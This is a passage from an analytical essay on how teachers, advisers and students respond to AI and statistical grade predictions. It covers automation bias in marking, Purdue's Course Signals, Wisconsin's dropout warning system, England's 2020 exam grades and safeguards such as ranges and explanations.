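Universities show most of their predictions to staff rather than students, so a wrong prediction may do little harm if the teacher or adviser notices the mistake. In the largest experiment on whether teachers notice, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a deliberately wrong mark, though the mark was for finished work rather than a prediction.

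### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the answer's five parts were correct. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

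| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers' marks stayed further from the fair mark when they thought the harsh 5 came from an AI. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics raises it to 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the 22% that the paper reports. Random assignment should make such adjustments matter little, so the true effect could well be closer to 14%.

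The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark, but the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The paper reports that, in a combined analysis, the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions.

The wrong mark skewed teachers' grading more than the label saying who had given it. Teachers removed 54% of the harsh error when it came from a colleague and 47% when it came from an AI. They were about equally poor at correcting lenient errors from either source, removing 36% of a colleague's and 40% of an AI's. These are averages, so a figure near 50% could mean that every teacher corrected half the error or that half the teachers corrected all of it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the experiment, states that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction",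 but these averages don't show how many teachers made a correction.

Some teachers may also have disagreed with the fair mark. If they thought the one wrong part was a serious mistake, they might have chosen 7 without any influence from the 5. Nobody marked the same exercise without a suggested mark, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the 5 affected them. The experiment also involved no real pupil, and half the teachers finished the survey in about seven minutes or less. Teachers might check more carefully when a pupil's grade depends on it, or less carefully at the end of a large pile of exams.

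When the mark was harsh, the AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It added 0.44 to 0.53 points to the distance in these groups, while its effect on the other teachers was small and not significant. According to the paper, some of these groups' intervals overlap, so it is too early to conclude that young or technically confident teachers are worse at checking an AI.

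Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took the AI's strictness as a sign of competence. Their statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect to how able teachers thought the grader was. But the paper contradicts itself by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability and, elsewhere, that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so those who left the 5 unchanged may have rated the grader as able in order to justify that choice.

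The ratings show that distrusting a machine doesn't stop people from relying on it. As Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

Every suggested mark was wrong, so ignoring the suggestions was always the right choice. The experiment could therefore detect too much reliance on the AI but not too little. The team has since registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

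### From marks to predictions

The Greek teachers left about half of the error in place even though they had a list that practically gave them the right answer. Teachers who see a predicted grade have nothing to check it against, so they are unlikely to do better at correcting errors in it.

The Greek teachers, however, knew nothing about the pupil. A teacher who has taught someone for months has other evidence, and in Raudenbush's review of expectation experiments, forecasts had less influence on teachers who already knew their pupils. People also know that forecasts can be wrong, whereas a mark looks more like a fact. Goulas and colleagues expect that ambiguity could make teachers either rely more on the machine or think more independently. I therefore think their result makes it plausible that teachers would trust harsh predictions too much, but the 22% figure can't be applied to predictions.

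An overly harsh prediction may cause the poor result it predicts, whereas an overly harsh mark stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

There is little direct evidence on how teachers and advisers use machine scores. In *'This Student Needs to Stay Back'*, Mai, Köchling and Wehner (2021) noted that research on how such systems influence instructors' judgement was still limited, although more and more schools and universities were using them. A good experiment would show teachers the same pupil's record with an "at risk" label, a "good" label or no label, and ask them to forecast the pupil's result. It should use real pupils whose results are already known, so that the researchers can include both right and wrong labels.

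The researchers would also need to know how much a label should change a teacher's mind. In the invented course from earlier, 15% of students fail, and the model flags 80% of those who will fail and 10% of those who will pass. A flag is therefore eight times as likely for a student who will fail as for one who will pass. If a teacher who knows a student well puts the chance of failure at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, a flag multiplies those odds by eight, to 8 to 19, which is a chance of 8/27 ≈ 30%. A teacher who stays at 5% trusts the flag too little, and one who jumps to 59%, the failure rate among all flagged students, trusts it too much.

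This calculation assumes that the teacher has information the model lacks, such as what the student said in a conversation last week. If the teacher is optimistic only because of quiz marks that the model already used, multiplying the odds counts those marks twice, and the right answer is probably closer to 59%.

Teachers who see a prediction have to combine it with what they know themselves, which experts find hard. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied professional radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight and treated the predictions as independent of their own information. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, though more information about the patient did.

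### When teachers and advisers reject a prediction

*Confirmation bias and trust* reports that science teachers who had tried several AI tools for schools were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew. The title describes this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing view. But reluctance alone doesn't prove bias, because a teacher can be right to disagree with a model. In the example above, the teacher should end up at 30%, well below the model's 59%.

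Teachers would be biased if they questioned the flags on pupils they believed in but accepted the flags on pupils they already expected to fail. Wrong flags would then harm the second group most, because nobody would challenge those flags. A school could check for this by asking teachers for their own forecasts before showing them the model's. At the end of the year, it could see whether the teachers or the model had been right more often when they disagreed, and whether teachers had checked unwelcome predictions more carefully than welcome ones.

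Some staff object to predictions for reasons that better accuracy wouldn't remove. Jones (2018) interviewed professional advisers at a public university or college that had recently adopted predictive software. The advisers rejected it partly because it was awkward to use, but they were also morally uncomfortable with it and believed that relying on predictions violated their duty to understand each student fully. Among the Greek teachers who commented on their reservations about AI grading, three in four raised ethical concerns, such as whether a machine would take account of illness or family problems, and one in four raised technical concerns.

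These concerns apply only partly to predictions. A pupil's illness raises a question of fairness when work is being marked, but for a prediction it is mostly missing information, which a teacher can add. Advisers can also use a forecast and still meet their duty to understand a student, as long as the forecast isn't all they consider.

In *Impressions and Strategies of Academic Advisors*, Méndez, Galárraga and colleagues (2023) studied how advisers at ESPOL in Ecuador used the iCoRA grade predictor. They found that advisers mostly kept to their usual strategies for recommending courses, and that their recommendations depended largely on the student's history. By contrast, the students in the first iCoRA study, also at ESPOL, had all named the predicted grades as the most important reason for their choices.

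Advisers may have been harder to sway because they already had a routine. ESPOL's advisers are lecturers with an average of 25 students each, whom they see twice a term, and many students arrive undecided about what to take (Méndez and colleagues). But it is difficult to tell from an adviser's recommendation whether the tool influenced it. If a student has failed two mathematics courses, the adviser may recommend against a third and the tool may predict a low grade in it, because both are relying on the same record. To measure reliance, researchers would have to change the prediction without changing the record.

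Advisers who override a tool aren't necessarily making a mistake, because course advice rarely has one right answer. The ten advisers surveyed for *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising* (2013) sometimes disagreed with the software and sometimes with one another. Nine of them gave first priority to degree requirements. They also argued that students are good at working out which courses they want, and that an adviser's real job is to discuss workload, careers and realistic goals. A predicted grade helps with only some of these topics. An adviser who recommends a hard course despite a low prediction may have understood the prediction and decided that the student needs the course.

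### What advisers know that a model doesn't

Records from Georgia State University give some idea of how often advisers act on information of their own. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in which 520 of 1,037 students were assigned to specially trained advisers. The advisers, but not the students, could see each student's risk level. The programme improved grades and graduation rates at Georgia State, but none of the ten other institutions in the trial found a significant benefit. The programme also included regular reviews of students' degree plans and more intensive advising, so the improvement can't be credited to the predictions alone.

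The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded what they had done by choosing from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending them to an instructor. The researchers then tested whether each action was still related to students' later results after accounting for the information available to an algorithm. For example, if students who are sent to an instructor consistently get different results from students with identical records who aren't, the advisers may have noticed something that the records didn't contain.

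Five kinds of action met this condition, more than the one or two expected by chance. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on such knowledge. The advisers' notes support this, since they mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

"Plausibly" matters here because if seeing an instructor helps everyone, this action would pass the test even if advisers chose students at random. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that records like these can't prove expertise by themselves. They also didn't have the risk levels that advisers saw at the time, so the study can't show when advisers followed or overrode an alert.

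### Predictions that saved advisers work

A large trial in China shows what an adviser can achieve with a prediction suited to the task. High-school graduates in Ningxia, one of the country's poorest provinces, take the national entrance exam and then submit a ranked list of colleges and majors. Many misjudge their chances of admission and end up at a less selective college than their score would have allowed. An adviser can estimate those chances for them, but this takes a lot of time.

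*Personalized Advising for College Match* (Ye, 2022) tested personal advice from experts who used a machine-learning model's predictions. In 2017, 5,647 randomly chosen students were offered this advice, 5,370 were offered a generic application guide, and 43,038 served as the control group. Students who took up the personal advice got into colleges whose entrance scores were 0.6 standard deviations higher. Ye had planned for about 20% of students to accept the offer. At that rate, the average gain across everyone offered the advice would be 0.12 standard deviations (0.6 × 0.2).

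Students from poorer families gained more than others. The advice made students better at judging where they could get in, and they acted on it. It didn't change which kinds of college or major they preferred. The benefit was similar to that of fully human advice the year before, with much less work for the advisers. That comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because it compares students from different years, who weren't randomly assigned to one kind of advice or the other.

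No group in the trial received the predictions without an adviser, so Ye ran a survey experiment in 2020 to separate their effects. Ye asked 2,542 high-school graduates from across China to apply to colleges on behalf of the same imaginary student. Expert advice on strategy didn't improve their choices by itself, but advice combined with data improved them considerably. An application list that Ye had produced with AI and registered in advance beat all 2,542 participants. But everyone applied for the same student in the same year, so this is only one test of the AI.

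Ningxia was a favourable case partly because the students had already taken the exam, so a discouraging prediction couldn't lower their score. The prediction was also directly relevant to the decision they had to make, and an adviser was there to explain it.

The gains might shrink if every student in the province received the same help. Good colleges have limited places, so a student who gets into a better one usually takes somebody else's place. Widespread use of the predictions could also make them wrong. If thousands of students saw a prediction that a particular college was easy to enter, many of them would apply and it would no longer be easy.

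Predicted course grades may be accurate enough for advisers to use when a mistake would do little harm. Media and Learning's *Predicting grades early* describes a grade predictor that Leiden University in the Netherlands has built for this purpose. Around the middle of the semester, its predictions are within one grade point for 62% of students. The article suggests that advisers use them for simple support such as a check-in email.

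## What happened where schools and universities used predictions at scale

Some institutions have used predictions for years with tens of thousands of learners, far more than most trials include. Their records can show how accurate a system was and how many people used it. These records are weaker evidence of how the system affected learners, because in everyday use institutions don't choose at random who gets the predictions.

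### Traffic lights at Purdue

Purdue University in Indiana began piloting Course Signals in 2006, and several companies later copied its design. The software combined students' current marks, activity on the course website and earlier records to predict how they would do in a course. Students saw the prediction as a traffic light from as early as the second week. Red meant "a high likelihood of failing" and yellow meant a potential problem, according to Purdue University's *Purdue-developed student intervention tech available nationally*. Teachers saw the light too and sent messages with advice. Struggling students also got increasingly insistent emails urging them to visit the tutoring centre.

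Purdue's staff published striking figures in EDUCAUSE Review in 2012.

| Signals courses taken | Students | Retained after one year | Retained after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83% | 69% |
| One | 1,311 | 97% | 87% |
| Two or more | 207 | 98% | 93% |

A year later, the university announced that taking two Signals courses raised the six-year graduation rate by 21.48%. One of its researchers, Matt Pistilli, called two courses "the magic number".

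*Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013), a post by the educational technologist Mike Caulfield on the blog Hapgood, offers a more mundane explanation. Students who stay at university take more courses, so they have more chances to take one that uses Signals. Staying would then lead to taking Signals courses, rather than the other way round.

Suppose a quarter of all courses use Signals, students end up in those courses by chance, and the software has no effect. Of 5,000 new students, 1,000 leave after a first semester of four courses, and 4,000 stay for the whole year and take ten courses. The year would then look like this:

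| Signals courses taken | Left | Stayed | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 316 | 225 | 42% |
| One | 422 | 751 | 64% |
| Two or more | 262 | 3,024 | 92% |

Software that has no effect can appear to more than double retention. Alfred Essa, who worked for the publisher McGraw-Hill, made the same point with a simulation in which students received chocolates instead of taking Signals courses. The e-Literate article *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* reports that students who received more chocolates also had higher retention.

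Caulfield's explanation doesn't account for everything in Purdue's data. Students who started in 2007 were much more likely to return for a second year if they had taken one Signals course than if they had taken none, but this difference had disappeared among students who started in 2009. Caulfield took this as confirmation, because once Signals had spread, even a student who left early would often have taken one Signals course. But in the simple model above, the odds of staying are 2.5 times as high with one Signals course as with none, whether 5% or 25% of courses use the software. Something else must have changed, perhaps the kinds of courses that used Signals or the students who took them. Slides by Campbell and Arnold, in *Course Signals*, show that students who took more Signals courses had lower average admission-test scores, so these students don't seem to have been stronger to begin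 with.

Purdue could have largely avoided the problem if it had grouped students by the courses they started in their first semester, before anyone had left. Pistilli told Straumsheim (2013), in *Student retention software comes under microscope*, that the team had done "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates". e-Literate's *68 Percent of Statistics Are Meaningless, Purdue University Edition* reported that a Purdue spokesman was still quoting the 20% figure two years after the critique. The critics have shown that these figures would look much the same if Signals had failed to keep students at Purdue, but they have not shown that it did fail.

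Purdue's results within single courses are better evidence, because students who stay enrolled longer aren't more likely to be counted. The university compared classes that used Signals with earlier classes taught by the same professor in the same term of the year. In statistics, the share of students with an A or B rose from 30% to 57%, and the share with a D or F fell from 31% to 14%. In psychology, the share with an A or B rose from 56% to 65%. But a professor who adopts new software may also change the teaching or the exam, and other things at Purdue were improving. Two-year retention among students who had taken no Signals course rose from 73% to 82% between the 2007 and 2009 intakes (Hapgood, *Course Signals and Analytics*, 2012). Higher marks in a Signals course might also come at the expense of other courses, if students moved their study time to the course with the red light.

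Purdue University also reported that 67% of pilot students who got a yellow or red light improved their effort and grade, as did 78% of those who got only red. We would need the same figures for equally weak students who saw no light, because someone doing very badly early in a course has more room to rise than to fall. Even if the program as a whole worked, the traffic light may have contributed little, since it came with messages and tutoring.

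### Motivation at Michigan

A red light could also change why students study. In 2015, Steven Lonn, Stephen Aguilar and Stephanie Teasley of the University of Michigan published a study of students in a summer programme preparing for university. Their advisers used an early-warning system that displayed current performance rather than a predicted grade. The students' motivation to master the material declined over the summer, and exposure to the display was associated with a larger decline.

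The American statistics trial raised the same worry about predicted grades, but here too cause and effect may be reversed. Advisers have most reason to show the display to students who are doing badly, and bad marks alone can put students off a subject. A later paper by Aguilar, Karabenick and others, listed in *Which Data Sets Are Preferred by University Students in Learning Analytics Dashboards?*, also concerns associations between seeing a dashboard and motivation. To find out whether the display itself puts students off, advisers would have to show it to a random half of students with similar marks.

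### Keen teachers at the Open University

OU Analyse, the Open University's prediction system, is mainly for teachers. Each week it predicts whether a student will submit the next assignment and shows the prediction in traffic-light colours, so that the teacher can get in touch before the deadline. Checking the predictions is optional, and many teachers with access have rarely or never done it.

A student-facing version shows learners their own engagement, a prediction for their next assignment and material that could help with it. The Open University also wants this version to encourage students to ask for support. In the university's design interviews, students were more interested in the recommended material than in the prediction.

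The university's evaluations have linked regular use of the dashboard by teachers to better student results. But teachers who check a dashboard every week probably also answer emails quickly and notice when a student goes quiet, and these habits may explain some of the difference. The Dutch dashboard trial had a similar self-selection problem, but here the teachers choose how often to use the dashboard.

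Suppose students pass 75% of the time if their teachers use the dashboard regularly and 70% of the time if they don't. If the figures were 74% and 69% the year before the dashboard arrived, the dashboard doesn't explain the five-point gap. Checking earlier results is a good start, but it can't rule out that some teachers began using the dashboard in the same year that they decided to put more work into their students.

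The bias can also make a useful tool look harmful, because a worried teacher may open the dashboard more often when the group is struggling. The university could get a clearer answer by introducing the dashboard in stages and choosing at random which teachers get it first. It should then compare everyone offered access, including teachers who never log in, with everyone still waiting.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

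Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system estimated every public middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, as a score from 0 to 100. The model used more than 40 pieces of information, including attendance, suspensions, test results, family income and race. Staff could log in to see the scores, and the department advised them to look first at pupils labelled "high risk".

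A pupil was labeled high risk if their score plus its margin of error was below 78.5. The margin was about three points for most pupils, so their cutoff was about 75.5. Each year about 11% of pupils were labeled high risk and 6% moderate risk.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the eighth-grade predictions for roughly 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and just under 70% of those rated high-risk. Given one pupil who would graduate and one who wouldn't, the model rated the second as the greater risk about 80% of the time.

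The system sorted pupils fairly well, but about seven in ten of those it labelled high risk graduated on time. A few may have graduated because the label brought them help, but the estimated benefit, discussed below, is far too small to explain most of these false alarms. The published rates also imply that only about half of the pupils who failed to graduate on time had been labelled high risk. More than a third had been labelled low risk, because that group was so large.

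The scores were much too pessimistic. In its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils had graduated on time. In Perdomo and colleagues' data, about 80% of non-white pupils with a score near 60 graduated, and so did about 80% of white pupils with a score near 35. A teacher who believed the department's explanation would have thought a white pupil with a score of 35 was unlikely to graduate on time.

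Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration benign because pupils with higher scores graduated more often, and schools mainly needed the ranking. But the ranking was wrong between white and non-white pupils. A white pupil with a score of 35 was as likely to graduate as a non-white pupil with a score of 60, yet a school working up from the lowest score would have reached the white pupil first.

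### Did the label help anyone graduate?

To estimate the label's effect, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below a cutoff, as Klenke and colleagues did to study warning emails. They included 1,888 pupils within one point of the cutoff, in districts that logged in at least once a year.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk gave an estimated gain of 2.2 points, which was also compatible with no effect. Five points is roughly the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. An effect that large would be remarkable for a label, which is a reason to suspect that luck inflated the estimate.

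The method also tests only part of the system, because it compares "high" with "moderate", both of which are warnings, and only for pupils near the line between them. If counsellors started with the lowest scores and ran out of time long before they reached 75, the label would make no difference for pupils near the line, even if pupils with scores of 30 got excellent help.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. About two thirds of districts logged in each year, but we don't know whether counsellors arranged help such as tutoring for flagged pupils or only read the list. If the true effect was zero, we can't tell whether the problem was the predictions, how schools used them or the help itself.

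Randomised trials of early-warning systems in other schools have found modest benefits at most. The largest covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with a system, but Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says the same trial also reduced course failures. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more pupils graduated.

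### False alarms and race

In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at learning of the system in their junior year of high school. They felt it was wrong that their skin colour could contribute to a "high risk" label, especially when the algorithm was often wrong. Earlier that year, The Markup had reported, citing an internal state analysis, that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

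Perdomo and colleagues found the scores more accurate for non-white pupils, which seems to contradict this finding. Both can be true because "false-alarm rate" has two meanings. It can be the share of flagged pupils who graduate anyway, or the share of graduates who had been flagged. An invented example shows how much the two can differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
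| Flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged pupils who graduate | 70 | 280 |
| Unflagged pupils who graduate | 870 | 580 |
| Share of flagged pupils who graduate | 70% | 70% |
| Share of graduates who had been flagged | 7% | 33% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a pupil in Group B who is going to graduate is more than four times as likely to get one as such a pupil in the other group. This is because Group B has more pupils at risk, so the model flags a larger share of its pupils, including those who will graduate. The gap The Markup reported is much easier to reconcile with this second measure, the share of eventual graduates who are flagged, because at any given score non-white pupils in Wisconsin graduated less often than white pupils. In 2019–20, 75% of Black pupils in the state graduated on time, compared with over 94% of white pupils.

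Better engineering can reduce these differences but not remove them all. When two groups graduate at different rates, an imperfect model can't have equally reliable flags for both groups and also the same rates of false alarms and missed dropouts in both, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

The right choice depends on what a flag leads to. If it brings tutoring, a false alarm does a pupil little harm, and the more serious injustice is that white pupils were prioritised over equally at-risk non-white pupils. If it mainly lowers teachers' expectations, the false alarms are worse, and they fell more heavily on Black pupils. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues an old habit of stigmatising "the dropout". That objection is strongest where a flag brings no help, since a pupil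 who gets a good tutor because of one still benefits. Wisconsin kept no record of the help pupils received, so nobody can say whether its flags mainly brought support or mainly lowered expectations.

### Could schools' records have done the same job?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed to score individual children. They trained one model on all the data, including data on individual pupils, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class results, budgets and local incomes. They then looked at the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk among 40,000 not used in training. In the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen only by school and district.

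The researchers' case depends on the assumption that help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points. Help would then produce five extra graduates per 100 pupils in either group, and the individual data would add nothing. But if help instead enabled one in five of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate to do so, the results would differ. The group chosen by the individual model has 39 such pupils per 100 and the group chosen by the school model has 32, so help would produce about eight extra graduates per 100 in the first group and six in the second. Using individual data would then produce roughly a fifth more extra graduates, which might or might not justify collecting the data. However, pupils in the second group had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

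Targeting schools overlooks struggling pupils in good schools, as the researchers acknowledge. About 10% of the pupils in the test were outside the school-based group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But a state can do things for a school that it can't do for a single pupil, such as pay for smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and the state can identify them without risk scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-based approach was "much more actionable". It works in Wisconsin because rich and poor families live in different districts, and the team warns against applying it to places like New York City.

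Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the Department of Public Instruction called this a pause to explore tools that would better meet schools' current needs. In August 2026, its website still listed the scores as unavailable and their future as under evaluation. Perdomo and colleagues had released their evaluation before the withdrawal, and they presented the final version at a computing conference in June 2025.

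### England's exam grades in 2020

In the other systems, an exam or a graduation eventually showed whether the prediction was right. In England in 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, produced grades from a statistical estimate instead. The estimate came from a standardisation formula, not machine learning, although protesters and newspapers called it "the algorithm".

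Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked their pupils in each subject. For most A-level classes, the formula used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. It took the grades that the school's pupils had earned in that subject in recent years, adjusted them for how this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because they had too little historical data. This tended to favour private schools, which have more small classes.

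Ofqual aimed to keep national standards steady, and its method largely did so, with calculated A-level grades only slightly higher overall than those of 2019. Almost 40% of the calculated grades were lower than the teacher's grade, but teachers had been generous on the whole, so a lower grade was not necessarily wrong.

A formula can predict a class's grade totals exactly and still give many pupils the wrong grade. Suppose it uses a school's record to give a class of 20 two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds, and the exam would have produced the same totals. If the teacher has ranked the second and third pupils in the wrong order, one wrongly gets a B and the other wrongly gets an A. If the same mistake happens at the boundaries between B and C and between C and D, six of the 20 pupils get the wrong grade, while the totals for the class, the school and the country are still correct.

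Even if the ranking is flawless, some grades will be wrong. One school may have three pupils who deserve an A when its past results allow for only two, while another has one fewer than expected. These errors cancel out in the national figures, but the third pupil at the first school can still lose a university place. An outstanding pupil at a school that had produced no top grades in recent years had little chance of getting one.

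Exams also give some pupils the wrong grade, but a pupil who sits one can improve the result by working and can ask for the paper to be re-marked. In 2020 there was no paper to re-mark, and a pupil's grade depended on the results of earlier pupils at the same school. Pupils also couldn't prove an estimate wrong, because the exam that would have tested it did not take place.

Pupils received the grades on 13 August, and after protests the government and Ofqual withdrew them four days later. Each pupil then got the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. This was easier to defend to individuals but made the national results much less accurate. About 38% of A-level grades in England were an A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before.

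## Safeguards in design, institutional rules and law

England withdrew its calculated grades after four days because pupils could see them and object. Most predicted scores get far less attention, so protection against over-trust has to come from how scores are displayed, the institution's rules or the law. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on predicted scores, and much of the evidence comes from practice questions or automatic marking.

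### Ranges and disclaimers

Designers can show a range instead of a single score, so that students don't treat the number as settled. A spreadsheet from a Canadian business course illustrates how wide an honest range can be. Armstrong (2013), in *A Preliminary Study of Grade Forecasting by Students*, let students predict their own grades from their marks so far. The final exam counted for half the grade, and one version of the spreadsheet predicted it with a formula based on an earlier class:

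exam mark = 18.04 + 1.135 × first test + 1.237 × second test.

A student with 20 points on the first test and 21 on the second gets a predicted exam mark of 18.04 + 22.70 + 25.98 = 66.7. If the student has already earned 38.7 points from tests and assignments, adding half the predicted exam mark (33.4) gives a predicted course grade of about 72.

Across 465 students, the mean absolute error was 5.8 points and the errors had a standard deviation of about 7.4. If the errors follow a bell curve, a student with a predicted score of 72 has a 50% chance of scoring between 67 and 77, and a 95% chance of scoring between about 58 and 86. At this university, the wider range runs from a D to an A, even though the student already knows the marks for half of the course. Some students would find that range useless, but leaving it out doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

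Students can also misread a range as showing what effort can achieve. The 86 reflects the model's past errors and doesn't mean that a hard-working student will reach it. Armstrong's spreadsheet avoided some of this confusion by also showing the lowest and highest grades still possible. For this student, those are 39 with a 0 on the exam and 89 with a 100.

Ranges probably make people less certain, since cautious probabilities had that effect in the experiment with blood cells. It is less clear whether they lead to better decisions. Students who tried iCoRA preferred a range to an exact grade but chose much the same courses with either. A university can at least check that about 95% of final grades fall inside its 95% ranges, for weak students as well as strong ones.

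A disclaimer is a simple safeguard. Armstrong's spreadsheet included a note asking students to "keep in mind that this is a forecast and not a guarantee", and explaining that their own studying would affect the result. Every student saw the same text, so the study can't show whether it helped. Valle and colleagues' predictive dashboard also had a disclaimer, but motivation still seemed to fall among the least interested students.

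A general disclaimer also doesn't help students decide how far to trust a particular prediction, because it applies equally to a poor forecast in week 2 and a good one in week 10. An error rate for each label and week, which Hasan and Khan had but didn't show, would be more useful.

### Telling students how accurate the system is

In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when students do get such figures. In an introductory computing course, 155 students wrote short explanations of what pieces of code did. An AI system marked the finished explanations and suggested improvements, but made no predictions.

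Eighty-one randomly chosen students first read that the researchers had checked the system on real students' answers, that it was about as accurate as human markers, that it judged overall meaning instead of looking for keywords, and that it was occasionally wrong. They then took a short quiz on this. Each of their exercises also showed the system's accuracy on that question and the number of answers used to calculate it. The other 74 students learned only that an AI was marking their work.

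Afterwards, students rated their agreement with statements about the system from −2 to 2.

| Statement | With information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The marking was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I would like this system to mark my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The researchers compared the groups on nine statements, so there was roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result even if the information had no effect. Students who had just read that the system was as accurate as a human might also have repeated this in the survey without being much more convinced of it.

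A larger problem is that more trust isn't always better. Good information should make people trust an accurate system more and an inaccurate one less, but Orgill and colleagues tested only one system. They also didn't report whether informed students were better at spotting wrong marks. A stronger trial would give some students an accurate system and others a poor one, then test whether the information widened the gap in trust between the two groups.

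Error rates need to be based on enough data. Orgill and colleagues aimed to test the system on at least 20 answers per question and to reach at least 80% accuracy. If it marked 16 of 20 answers correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 58% to 92%. A university that publishes the error rate of a risk label should therefore also publish how many past students the rate is based on, as Orgill and colleagues did with the number of answers for their exercises.

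### Explaining an individual score

A dashboard can also explain why a student got a particular score. In *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* (Chen, 2025), 39 university students wrote a summary of a research paper with help from a chatbot, while a dashboard scored their progress and their draft. Of these, 22 randomly chosen students could click on a score to read the reasons for it, get suggestions and ask follow-up questions. The other 17 saw only the charts.

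The two groups' summaries were similar in quality, averaging 15.7 points out of 21 with explanations and 14.9 without (p = 0.52). On a ten-question test about how to write such summaries, students with explanations averaged 90% and the others 82% (p = 0.026). Chen concludes that explanations led to deeper understanding. That is plausible, because the explanations and the test both covered what makes a good summary. But the students took no such test beforehand, and in groups this small, a few students who already knew the rules could account for the difference.

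Explaining a predicted grade would be less likely to bring the same benefit. A student whose draft loses points for leaving out the results can add them and learn something about writing. But a low predicted grade may reflect rare visits to the course website, and visiting more often won't necessarily raise the final grade. Students may also not read the explanation, as the iCoRA studies found.

Explanations of predictions are most useful for finding errors. For instance, a student who works from printed notes can see that a warning may be wrong if the explanation shows that it depends on clicks. Researchers could test this by showing explanations to a random half of students and measuring whether this helps them discount wrong predictions more than right ones, rather than asking whether they liked the explanations.

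### Advice and confidence ratings in a practice exam

Many of the Open University students wanted advice as well as numbers. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, Karger and Ravi, 2025) describes a trial that tested whether advice improves exam results, in a biology course at the University of California, Davis. The course's 1,002 students could use an online system before each of three midterm exams. The advice accompanied practice questions, not a predicted score.

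Each practice exam had 25 multiple-choice questions. For every question, students had to choose an answer, rate how confident they were and explain their reasoning. They saw which answers were right only after finishing the whole exam. The system then gave one of four kinds of feedback, assigned separately for each student and question, so every student got a mixture. The researchers compared students' scores on midterm questions about the same topics.

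| Feedback on the practice question | Average score on related midterm questions |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 73.0% |
| Right or wrong, with textbook links | 73.9% |
| Right or wrong, with comments written by an AI | 74.5% |
| Right or wrong, with links and comments | 72.6% |

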